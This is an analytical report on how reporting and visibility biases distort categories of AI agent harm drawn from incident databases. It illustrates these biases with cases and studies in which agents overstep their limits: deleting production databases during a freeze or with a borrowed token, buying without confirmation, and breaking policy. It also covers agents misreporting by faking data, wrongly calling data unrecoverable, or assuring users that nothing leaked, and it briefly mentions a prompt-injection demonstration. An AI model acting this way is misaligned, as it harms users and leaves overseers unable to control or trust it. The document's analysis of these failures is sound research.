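# Visibility and Reporting Biases in Categories of AI Agent Harm Drawn from Incident Reports

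## Agent incidents and the categories drawn from them

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as typed commands, a web browser, an account or a payment card, to complete a task for someone. Agents sometimes cause harm, and users and journalists write about it. Public databases collect these accounts, and researchers sort them into categories of harm that help developers decide what to test for and guard against. Some harms reach the databases far more easily than others. This difference, known as visibility and reporting biases, affects any list of categories built from the databases.

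### Two familiar cases and a quieter one

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's social media posts, reported that the agent deleted a live company database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent had also faked data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). It then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried rolling it back to an earlier state anyway and recovered the data, as the technology blogger Jack Vanlightly noted. The event's heading on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still ends with the loss of production data.

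Earlier that year Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought the eggs and had them delivered to his door for $31.43, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database. It should have asked for confirmation before paying. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

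Microsoft introduces a set of tests for business agents with an example in which an agent confirms a customer's special request about a booking but never saves it. The transcript looks like a success, but the field for special requests is empty, and the customer finds out at check-in. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) looked for similar damage on a larger scale, putting 19 language models through long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation. By the end, even the strongest models of April 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content through sparse but severe errors. The jobs were simulations, so nobody lost anything, but an office that ran them on its own files would have had no missing database or strange charge to alert it to the damage.

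Quiet failures at real companies occasionally become public. Digital Today reported on a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy, and on a drinks maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

### What counts as an incident

Researchers disagree about how much a system must do by itself to count as an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) requires a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes any AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some degree of autonomy and acts toward a user's goals. This broader definition covers much that a stricter one would exclude,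 such as an incident in which an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked it for a more professional headshot. Anyone comparing two lists of agent harms should therefore first check how each list defines an agent.

An agent incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or nearly did. If Replit's platform had refused the delete command, Lemkin would never have lost the database, but the event would still have been an incident, of the kind called a near miss. The AI Incident Database also counts near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes its editors' definition, which covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so an allegation is enough. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "incident" only for events that led to harm, and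 "hazard" for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that a harm could occur. The distinction matters for agents because security researchers often make them misbehave on purpose. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classifies this as demonstrated because no source documents harm to a customer, and it classifies the Replit deletion as realised.

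Silent harm is harm that gives the people affected no obvious sign that it has happened, such as altered records or leaked data. It differs from "silent failure", which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines as a run in which the agent leaves its task incomplete but raises no exception, returns no error code and shows no unusual delay. That definition depends on the signals that reach whoever monitors the software, not on what the victims can see. An agent that completed its task but also copied a customer list to a public folder would cause silent harm without failing at the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a safety audit of agent runs found similar cases. It flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. The tasks required none of them, 75% were irreversible,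 and a run could score as solved even though it had done real harm.

### How reports become categories

Three general repositories collect public accounts of AI incidents, including incidents involving agents. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into incidents. AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository) is a manually curated collection of incidents and public controversies. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to label clusters of news stories as incidents, hazards or neither. In June 2026, AIAAIC held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor, many of them duplicates.

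Evaluators, who test whether agents are safe, could work without incident reports, since experts already list what might go wrong. But Wang and colleagues point out that categories drawn from threat models or staged failures describe what a system might do, not which failures recur in use. Kumar and colleagues found an example of this gap. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, begin with an attacker, while 92 of the records in their registry involve no attacker, as was also true of the Lemkin and Fowler incidents.

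An incident-derived category is a type of harm or failure that researchers define by sorting collected reports rather than thinking it up in advance. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

The researchers began with all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. Many incidents involving agents do not have the word "agent" in the title, so they also searched for the names of 98 agent products, the repositories' "agentic" tag, and the word "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates and checked the remaining 950 against the linked news reports. They then excluded 135 that did not concern a real agent, 52 in which the agent had caused no failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695. To check whether the screening depended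 on who did it, two of the researchers separately judged the same 50 candidates. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85.

The next step was coding, or assigning reports to categories. The same two researchers took a random 200 incidents, wrote a short description of what had broken down in each, and grouped similar descriptions. The whole team then debated the groups, merging those that described the same breakdown and splitting those that covered two. For example, they separated visible failures that the user has no chance to stop from failures that continue after the user tries to stop them. After each revision, the two researchers recoded the 200 incidents to check that the categories still fitted. More than sixteen rounds of this produced a codebook of written definitions and criteria for 12 "failure modes". The two researchers then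 applied the codebook to the whole collection, and an incident could fall under several modes.

The choice of what to sort incidents by has a large effect on the resulting categories. Wang and colleagues use Replit's deletion as an example of "insufficient control", because the agent ignored a freeze that the user had imposed. In April 2026 a coding agent running in the code editor Cursor wiped the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Wang and colleagues use a Cursor deletion of the same speed to illustrate "no timely intervention". Sorting by type of damage would have put both of their examples under data loss.

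Researchers usually stop adding categories at saturation, when further reports yield no new ones. Wang and colleagues tested for saturation by sampling 280 records that their searches had passed over. They found 23 incidents that belonged in the collection, and all 23 fitted the existing failure modes. The test is fair for the two repositories, but it cannot detect a kind of failure that neither contains.

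In Wang and colleagues' collection, 261 incidents fall under the failure mode in which agents go beyond what the user delegated, and 38 fall under the mode in which users cannot tell what the agent is doing or has done. Wang and colleagues do not infer that overstepping is nearly seven times as common, because their collection reflects which failures somebody publicly documented, and a user who cannot tell what an agent has done would have difficulty documenting it.

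### The four steps

Before a harm can enter a collection like this one, it has to pass four steps:

- Noticing: someone becomes aware that harm has occurred.
- Tracing: someone works out that an agent caused it.
- Disclosure: someone who knows makes it public.
- Entry: a database picks up the report and accepts it.

Mengesha and colleagues describe much the same path as a funnel with six filters. They treat the creation and survival of a record as a separate filter, and they split entry into a database into two, since a report may be missed or may be found and judged out of scope.

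The visibility of a category of harm is the probability that a harm of that category ends up as a record in the collection. It is the product of four probabilities:

visibility = P(noticed) × P(traced, if noticed) × P(disclosed, if traced) × P(entered, if disclosed)

Because the terms multiply, a harm that almost nobody notices has almost no visibility, however willing its victims would be to complain.

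Lemkin's case easily passed every step. A missing database is hard to overlook, and the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation. Lemkin posted about it to a large audience, and press coverage supplied the AI Incident Database's reports. Fowler had a newspaper column in which to report his case. The customer whose request never reached the booking would learn of the problem at check-in, but would probably blame the front desk. If the staff traced the mistake to the agent, they would have little reason to publish it, and a reader who came across the story might not think it worth submitting.

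### The claim that subtle failures are missing

In a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute list the sharing of failure data among the open problems of governing agents. They argue that the general repositories capture harms only once they are public, and that concern for reputation keeps organisations from reporting. The public therefore learns mainly of "the most dramatic and public failures", such as the Replit deletion and the case of a director of alignment at Meta whose agent, built on the open-source OpenClaw software, deleted her emails. Reid and colleagues see no collection for the "more subtle and unexpected failures that regularly occur" and that organisations discover internally.

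They give no figures for this claim, which is a judgement informed by consulting insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups about how businesses use agents. The claim also covers only failures that organisations discovered internally but did not disclose. Harms that nobody has discovered would also be missing from incident reports, and better reporting would not add them.

For silent harms in general, the claim is that they are common and that the public record lacks them. These two parts need separate tests because either could be true without the other. If silent harms are rare, their absence barely distorts the categories. If they are common but reach the repositories about as often as deletions do, the categories are sound and the collection is at worst small.

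The document-editing experiment makes it plausible that silent harms are common, but it used simulated jobs, so it cannot show how often real ones go wrong. A direct test needs evidence from outside public reports, such as logs, the stored records of what an agent read, wrote and did. The repositories do contain some silent harms. Wang and colleagues have a mode for errors that nobody notices before they affect later actions or other people, and it includes a faulty access check, written by the app-building agent Lovable, that shipped in more than 170 apps. Companies also sometimes publish problems they discover themselves, although *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of the 19 agent incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October 2026 came to light only months after they happened. Somebody eventually found the problem in all of these cases, so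 they are a poor guide to how many problems remain unfound.

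## How unequal reporting changes the share of each category

Suppose agents corrupt ten files for every database they delete, but a deletion is a hundred times as likely as a corrupted file to appear in a collection of reports. The collection will then hold about ten deletions for every corrupted file. The same reasoning works for any number of categories.

### The share formula

Three quantities describe a category of harm, c:

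- p_c, its true share, is the fraction of all harms that belong to it, whether or not anyone reports them.
- v_c, its visibility, is the product of the probabilities of noticing, tracing, disclosure and entry.
- q_c, its reported share, is the fraction of the records that belong to it.

The reported share follows from the other two:

q_c = p_c v_c / Σ_k p_k v_k

The numerator is the fraction of all harms that belong to category c and become records. The denominator adds up this fraction over every category k (written Σ_k), which gives the fraction of all harms that become records. This is the average visibility of a harm. A category's share of the records is larger than its true share when its visibility is above this average, and smaller when it is below. A category with three times the average visibility has three times its true share of the records.

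McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019) tested the same formula on DNA sequencing of bacterial mixtures in *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*. Every step of sequencing, from breaking open the cells to copying the DNA, works better for some species than others. The paper's model multiplies these efficiencies across the steps, just as visibility is the product of the four probabilities. The researchers checked it against another team's measurements of 71 samples, each containing equal amounts of two to seven species. The measured proportions were far from equal, and the error for a given species changed in size and even in direction from one mixture to the next. But the error in the ratio between any two species stayed much the same, as the model predicts.

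Incident researchers have no set of incidents whose true mix of categories is known, so they cannot check their counts against one. The visibility of each category can also change, because it depends on what people notice and choose to publish.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They describe 1,000 harms caused by agents, divided into four categories.

| Category | Harms | Noticed × traced × disclosed × entered | Visibility | Expected reports | Share of harms | Share of reports |
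|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 50 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.0855 | 4.3 | 5% | 57% |
| Wrong purchases | 100 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.0243 | 2.4 | 10% | 32% |
| Privacy leaks | 250 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.6 | 25% | 8% |
| Silent corruption | 600 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.2 | 60% | 2% |

On average, about 7.5 of the 1,000 harms are reported. Deletions, the rarest harm, account for more than half of these reports, while corruption, the most common, is almost absent.

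Corruption is 12 times as common as deletion, but a deletion is 285 times as likely to be recorded, so the collection should hold about 24 deletions for each case of corruption. The factor of 285 is the product of smaller differences at each step. A deletion is 9.5 times as likely to be noticed, 3 times as likely to be traced, 4 times as likely to be disclosed and 2.5 times as likely to be entered. Better detection alone would not put the categories in the right order, because even if people noticed corruption as reliably as they notice deletions, the collection would still hold 2.5 deletions for each case of corruption.

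A gap of 285 is large, but large gaps also occur in fields with far better records. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counts food poisoning through a similar chain. A sick person must see a doctor and give a specimen, and a laboratory must test for the right germ and find it. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated that 52.8 people fall ill with *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea, for every laboratory-confirmed case. For invasive *Listeria*, which puts most of its victims in hospital, the figure is 1.7. A *Listeria* infection is therefore about 31 times as visible as a *Campylobacter* infection, even though the US has an established surveillance system for both.

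Data breaches in American health care show a gap closer to the one in the invented example. Health organisations must report breaches to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which publishes separate figures for breaches affecting at least 500 people and for smaller ones. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024, hacking caused 534 of the 663 large breaches (81%) but only 885 of the 74,299 smaller ones (1%). Unauthorised access or disclosure, such as sending test results to the wrong patient, accounted for 94% of the smaller breaches.

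Anyone who saw only the large breaches would put hacking's share at 81%, when it is about 2% of all reported breaches. The 500-person threshold acts like a step in the chain because 38% of hacking reports pass it, more than 240 times the 0.15% of unauthorised access reports that do.

The list of large breaches is still a good guide for some purposes. Hacking accounted for 99% of the people affected, so an official who wants to protect the most patients should worry about hacking. The same argument supports incident-derived categories of agent harm when larger harms are more visible, because the harms people report then tend to be the ones that matter most. The argument is weaker for silent harms, which can be large and still give nobody a reason to look. An agent that alters a thousand medical records may attract less attention than one that deletes a single file somebody needs that afternoon.

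### Wrong shares and missing categories

Collecting more reports does not correct the shares. With 10,000 harms in the same proportions, the expected number of records rises from 7.5 to 75, but deletions still make up 57% of them because the number of harms cancels out of the formula.

Collecting more reports reduces only the random scatter around that figure. In a collection of 75 records, the share of deletions would usually fall between 46% and 68%. In a collection of about 7,500, drawn from a million harms, it would usually fall between 56% and 58%. The larger collection would give an analyst good statistical grounds for confidence in an estimate far above the true share of 5%.

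Survey statisticians know this problem well. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's summary of what he calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a study of large online surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, explains that as a self-selected sample grows, the random error becomes very small but the bias remains. Nearly all the error left is then bias.

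A larger collection does make it less likely that a category is missing altogether. Each case of corruption in the example has a 0.9997 probability of being left out of the collection, so the probability that all 600 are left out is 0.9997^600, or about 84%. A researcher sorting the reports from these 1,000 harms would therefore probably have no corruption category. With ten times as many harms, the probability of having no reports of corruption falls to 17%. With about 17 times as many, which would yield around 125 records, there is a 95% chance of at least one report of corruption.

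The category would then be on the list, but its expected share of the records would still be about 2%. A researcher who found the first report of corruption after several years of collecting might also mistake it for a new kind of failure, even though it had been the most common kind all along.

These probabilities assume that each harm becomes known independently of the others. Silent harms may come to light in batches, for instance when a company finds one mistake and then checks a year of its agent's work. If corruption always surfaced ten cases at a time, with the same average number of reports, the chance of seeing none among the 1,000 harms would rise from 84% to about 98%. With 10,000 harms, the chance would still be 84%.

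If a category of harm has no chance of passing one of the steps between occurring and being recorded, collecting more reports will not make it appear in the data. Kumar and colleagues, for example, exclude deepfakes and disputes over training data from their Agent Incident Registry, so neither will appear under these rules, however large the registry becomes. This gap is deliberate, and the published scope makes it clear. Harms that nobody is able to notice will also be missing, but no document lists them as excluded.

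### Categories that easy reporting enlarges

Reported shares must add up to 100%, so if under-reporting lowers one category's share, the combined share of the others rises. A category can therefore be badly under-reported and still over-represented. In the example, only 2.4% of wrong purchases are recorded, but the average visibility is even lower, at 0.75%, so their share of the reports is more than three times their share of the harms.

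News coverage can greatly distort the share of each category, and the general repositories draw heavily on news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with articles mentioning those causes in The New York Times, The Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In The New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths.

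Incident databases should be less skewed than this. A single murder can produce hundreds of articles, but the AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event into one incident, though this does not correct for events that no newspaper covers.

Among agent incidents, unequal reporting most clearly enlarges the share of demonstrations by security researchers, whose job is to find and publish weaknesses. Of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, 285 are research demonstrations or vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors, and only five of those 285 involved harm to a real party. Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers 336 records of generative AI systems that took an action, and 24% of these involved realised harm. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding them raises the figure to 31%. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the percentage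 as a description of their collection, not of the risk of using an agent.

### False trends

As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count of reports in a category combines how much people use agents, how often each use causes the harm, and how visible the harm is. For chatbots and self-harm, they estimate that the number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, while harm per relevant conversation fell by almost half because use grew faster. Over the same period, matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve.

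A change in visibility can produce a trend even when use and harm stay the same. The table below uses the invented example again. Each row has the same 1,000 harms, with one probability changed.

| Change | Expected reports | Deletions | Wrong purchases | Privacy leaks | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 57% | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| A new product highlights every edit an agent makes, and the chance of noticing corruption rises from 0.1 to 0.6 | 8.4 | 51% | 29% | 7% | 13% |
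| A publicised deletion prompts other victims to speak up, and the chance of disclosing a deletion rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 11.8 | 73% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| A law requires companies to disclose privacy leaks, and the chance of disclosing one rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 12.5 | 34% | 19% | 45% | 1% |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.)

The new product multiplies reports of corruption by six, so its makers might appear to have caused the problem they made visible. After the publicised case, total reports rise by 57%. The reporting law makes privacy leaks the largest category and reduces the share of deletions from 57% to 34%. A reader could attribute that fall to better safeguards, though just as many people report deletions as before. Most leaks still go unrecorded, because the law changes only disclosure and nobody notices 90% of leaks.

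Rules of this kind have already changed counts for automated vehicles. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires named companies to report certain crashes, but it narrowed the requirement in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its driverless car and causes minor damage, unless the crash meets a criterion for serious cases, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment. NHTSA intended to filter out many cases in which a stationary car was struck. A chart of reported crashes that spans June 2025 could therefore show a drop even if the cars drove no differently.

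Visibility can also differ between companies at any one time. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Ranking manufacturers by the number of reports could penalise the one with the best monitoring. The same would apply to agent developers if one searched its logs for failures and published the results while its competitors did not.

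For some collections, even the direction of the false trend is hard to predict. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers AI Incident Database counts as a possible measure of risk for insurers. It notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports, which makes incidents seem to grow with use. As AI becomes routine, however, each incident may attract less coverage, and under-reporting may get worse. The two effects push the count in opposite directions, and one cannot tell from the count alone how large each effect is.

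A category's share of reports can mislead even when the visibility of every category stays constant. If developers prevented nine out of ten deletions in the example by requiring a person to confirm them, the share of wrong purchases among the reports would rise from 32% to 66%. Agents would make no more wrong purchases than before, and the true share of wrong purchases would rise only from 10% to 10.5%.

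A reported share can move in the opposite direction from the true one. McLaren and colleagues illustrate this with two mixtures of three species. The third species falls from a third of the first mixture to a fifth of the second, but its measured share rises from 24% to 42% because a hard-to-detect species dominates the second mixture and lowers the average detection rate.

Unequal reporting makes the ratio between two categories wrong, but the change in that ratio can still be right. In the example with fewer deletions, the true number of wrong purchases per deletion rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, and the reported number also rises tenfold, from about 0.57 to 5.7. The same is true of the count for a single category. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this property when they argue that stable biases cancel out in a comparison between two periods. Their argument is sound for counts and ratios,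 provided that visibility is stable, but it does not extend to percentages of a collection.

### When the bias does no harm

If every category has the same visibility v, then v cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula, leaving q_c = p_c. The reports are then a small but representative sample. Categories can have the same visibility even if they differ at the individual steps, since a harm that people seldom notice but always disclose can be as visible as one that they always notice but seldom disclose.

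Nobody can check this condition from the reports alone. The collection in the example would look the same if all four categories had equal visibility and deletions really were 57% of harms. Choosing between the two explanations requires outside information about the categories' relative visibility. The little evidence available suggests that visibility is unequal. Mengesha and colleagues judge that acute, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims are far more likely to enter a database than slow, diffuse ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, reaches a similar view about harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Both are judgements by people who have worked closely with the repositories, and neither includes a measurement of visibility.

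A weaker condition is enough to tell which of two categories is more common. The more common one just can't be too much harder to see. Corruption is 12 times as common as deletion in the example, so it would still come first in the reports as long as deletions were less than 12 times as visible.

Some uses of the categories don't depend on counts. Kumar and colleagues recommend their registry for finding relevant cases and for checking which kinds of failure a test suite leaves out, and they warn against using it to estimate failure rates. The Replit deletion alone is enough reason to test whether a coding agent respects a freeze, regardless of whether deletions are 5% or 57% of harms. A developer who uses the categories this way can still miss a category that has no reports. In the example, a developer who wrote one test for every category in the collection would have an 84% chance of writing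 none for silent corruption.

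## Why some harms are noticed and others are not

People are most likely to notice a harm when it is sudden and complete, affects something they use every day, and reaches somebody who is able to complain. They can compare a sudden change with what came before, and they won't mistake a complete loss for a normal result. If the thing is used daily, somebody will soon look at it, and a person able to complain knows what should be there and whom to tell. A deleted database usually meets all of these conditions, while a wrong figure in one old record may meet none.

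### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a login credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database and backups at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

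Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. The deletion appears on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page and in the OECD monitor.

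Railway later recovered all of the customer's data, and customers can now undo such deletions for 48 hours, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Lemkin also recovered the data that Replit's agent had deleted. Both losses were total for a while, which was enough to make them public.

The deletion also led to a less visible problem. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup. Firms that had signed up after the backup was made were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Crane found this while repairing the larger damage and expected it to take weeks to sort out. If the agent had caused only this mismatch, or had removed one booking in fifty, a rental clerk would occasionally have seen a customer with no reservation and probably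 blamed human error.

### Two faults in apps built with Lovable

Wang and colleagues describe a faulty Lovable access check whose logic was reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. They say it shipped in more than 170 apps, but their account combines two discoveries from different years, which TechRadar reports separately.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) is the source of the figure of 170. Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, was examining Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing the site's database request, Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users. The database lacked working row-level security, the rules that decide which records each visitor may see. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same thing on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public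 showcase. It worked on 170 of them (10.3%), where the rules were missing or weak rather than reversed. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and access keys.

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in a single app, six of them critical. According to *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026), the login check was reversed, so it blocked legitimate users and gave access to strangers who had not logged in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, some of them belonging to schoolchildren. Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

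Users locked out by the reversed check could complain, but there was no similar sign that records were exposed in Khan's app or in Palmer's 170. Nothing went missing from the tables, and an owner who tried out the app would see the expected pages and features. The people whose details were in the tables had not built the app and could not tell who was reading them. A stranger who copied the data had good reason to keep quiet. Nothing visibly changed either, since an app can have a fault like this from the day it goes live.

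The people who found these faults were looking for them. A Palantir engineer independently discovered the weakness Palmer had reported, and described it publicly in April 2025. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) describes a search by the security firm RedAccess that found more than 5,000 apps leaving company or personal data open, made with Lovable, Replit and other tools. Automatic checks can also make an app seem safer than it is. Lovable added a security scanner a month after Palmer's first warning, but Palmer found that it tested only whether a rule existed, not whether it worked.

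Palmer's scan is some of the better evidence that silent faults are common, because it covered real apps and counted those that passed as well as those that failed. It is a weaker measure of harm. The script checked only home pages, so it would have missed faults deeper in an app, and an open table shows that strangers could read the data, not that anyone with bad intentions did. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), one of the platforms similarly replied that a publicly accessible app is not in itself evidence of a breach. Lovable disputes that the flaw Palmer reported is its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability listings of Spain's cybersecurity institute, notes the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting an app's data.

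### Corrupted documents

A corrupted document still opens, and most of it reads correctly. Suppose an office asks an agent to update a long price list. The agent rewrites the file, updating the requested prices but dropping a line elsewhere. It saves the result under the same name, which removes the easiest way to compare the two versions. Anyone who checks the work will look at the requested prices, which are correct. When the next request comes, the agent starts from the damaged file as if it were the original.

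*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 lost an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. Their developers have since released stronger models. Giving the models tools did not improve the results, and larger documents, longer jobs and irrelevant files all made the damage worse.

If the damage built up evenly, a 25% loss over 20 interactions would mean losing about 1.4% at each one (0.986^20 ≈ 0.75). Someone who read ten randomly chosen passages after the first interaction would have an 87% chance of picking no damaged ones. After the twentieth, that chance would be about 6%, but the reader would have trouble recognising the damage, since a plausible wrong number looks like any other to someone without the original. The study describes the errors as sparse but severe, so real damage is probably more concentrated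 than this calculation assumes, and spot checks would miss it more often.

In a real office, unlike in these simulated jobs, people may keep earlier versions, ask for fewer edits in a row, or correct an error before the next request, any of which would reduce the damage. The experiment shows that agents can do a lot of this kind of harm before anything looks wrong.

### Private data in the wrong hands

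When information is copied, the original stays where it was, so its owner sees nothing missing. An agent may also disclose information in a message that otherwise does what the user wanted. The person it concerns may not be part of the conversation, and the recipient may not realise that the sender didn't mean to share it. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an Amazon Alexa recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only because the recipient told them.

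*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 leading agents that operate personal applications such as email, calendars and to-do lists. It judged disclosures by contextual integrity, the principle that information from one setting may be inappropriate in another even if it is not secret. For example, a doctor's appointment in a user's calendar would be out of place in a message to a client, though not in one to a spouse. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%.

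Goel and Gurevych built the scenarios around three known weaknesses. An agent might pick up a forbidden item because it sat next to the right one on the screen, give out personal details in answer to a vague request, or send something to a person who should not receive it. The 67.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents leak in ordinary use, but it does show that most of these agents had no reliable defence when a task gave them an opportunity to overshare.

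Checking only the first message an agent sends may miss leaks of private information that build up over a conversation. *Loose Lips* (2026) simulated conversations in which one agent contacted another for a set purpose, and measured how much private information had leaked after each round. For one small model, the cumulative leakage rate rose from 15.8% after the first round to 49.5% after the sixth. With an alternative set of instructions, it rose from 18.9% to only 28.0%. A one-round test would have made the original instructions look slightly safer, although they leaked far more by the sixth round.

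An agent can leak private information without writing it in any message. *AgentTell* (2026) studies side channels, through which a website can learn something private from a browser agent's actions. For example, importing a user's health records from another service reveals that the user has an account there. In one such scenario, Claude declined the import for that reason and entered the details by hand. Agents usually protected the names of services people used but often gave away personal attributes and account settings. To notice such a leak, a user would have to work out what each click had revealed.

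Asking the agent would not have been a safe alternative. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which information leaked, the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. The researchers counted only explicit, unqualified assurances, and found them with all six underlying models they tested.

Each of these rates comes from a test. The evidence from real use, such as the exposed apps that Palmer and RedAccess found, concerns the software that agents write rather than the messages they send.

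### Broken rules behind correct results

A company may require its agent to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. If the agent skips the check but changes the right booking for the right customer, the customer is satisfied and the company's records show a normal change. The rule is there to stop impostors. Until one calls, only someone who compares the agent's steps with the company's rules, which most customers have never read, will notice the breach.

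Researchers have looked for such breaches in simulated work, mostly customer service, by examining runs that reached the correct result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), *Willful Disobedience* (2026) and *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) report very different rates.

| Study | Model or benchmark | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Task Completion* | GPT-5 | about 27% |
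| *Beyond Task Completion* | Mistral, retail and airline tasks | 76% and 78% |
| *Willful Disobedience* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, customer service | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | Airline tasks, two sets of runs | 1 of 152 (0.7%) and 10 of 189 (5%) |
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking | 71 of 570 (12%) |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts as a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* scores each run 1 or 0 on whether it reached the right result and on each of six further checks, then multiplies the seven scores, so a single 0 makes the total 0. It calls a run that reached the right result but scored 0 overall a "corrupt success". Four of the six checks concern procedure, but the other two concern whether the agent followed the user's intent and answered the user's questions. Some of GPT-5's 27% may therefore be poor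 service rather than broken rules.

The 83% figure in *Willful Disobedience* is even less alarming than it looks. Across all the runs, 449 of the 723 violations involved writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The system's instructions forbade this, but it is hard to see whom it would hurt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now.

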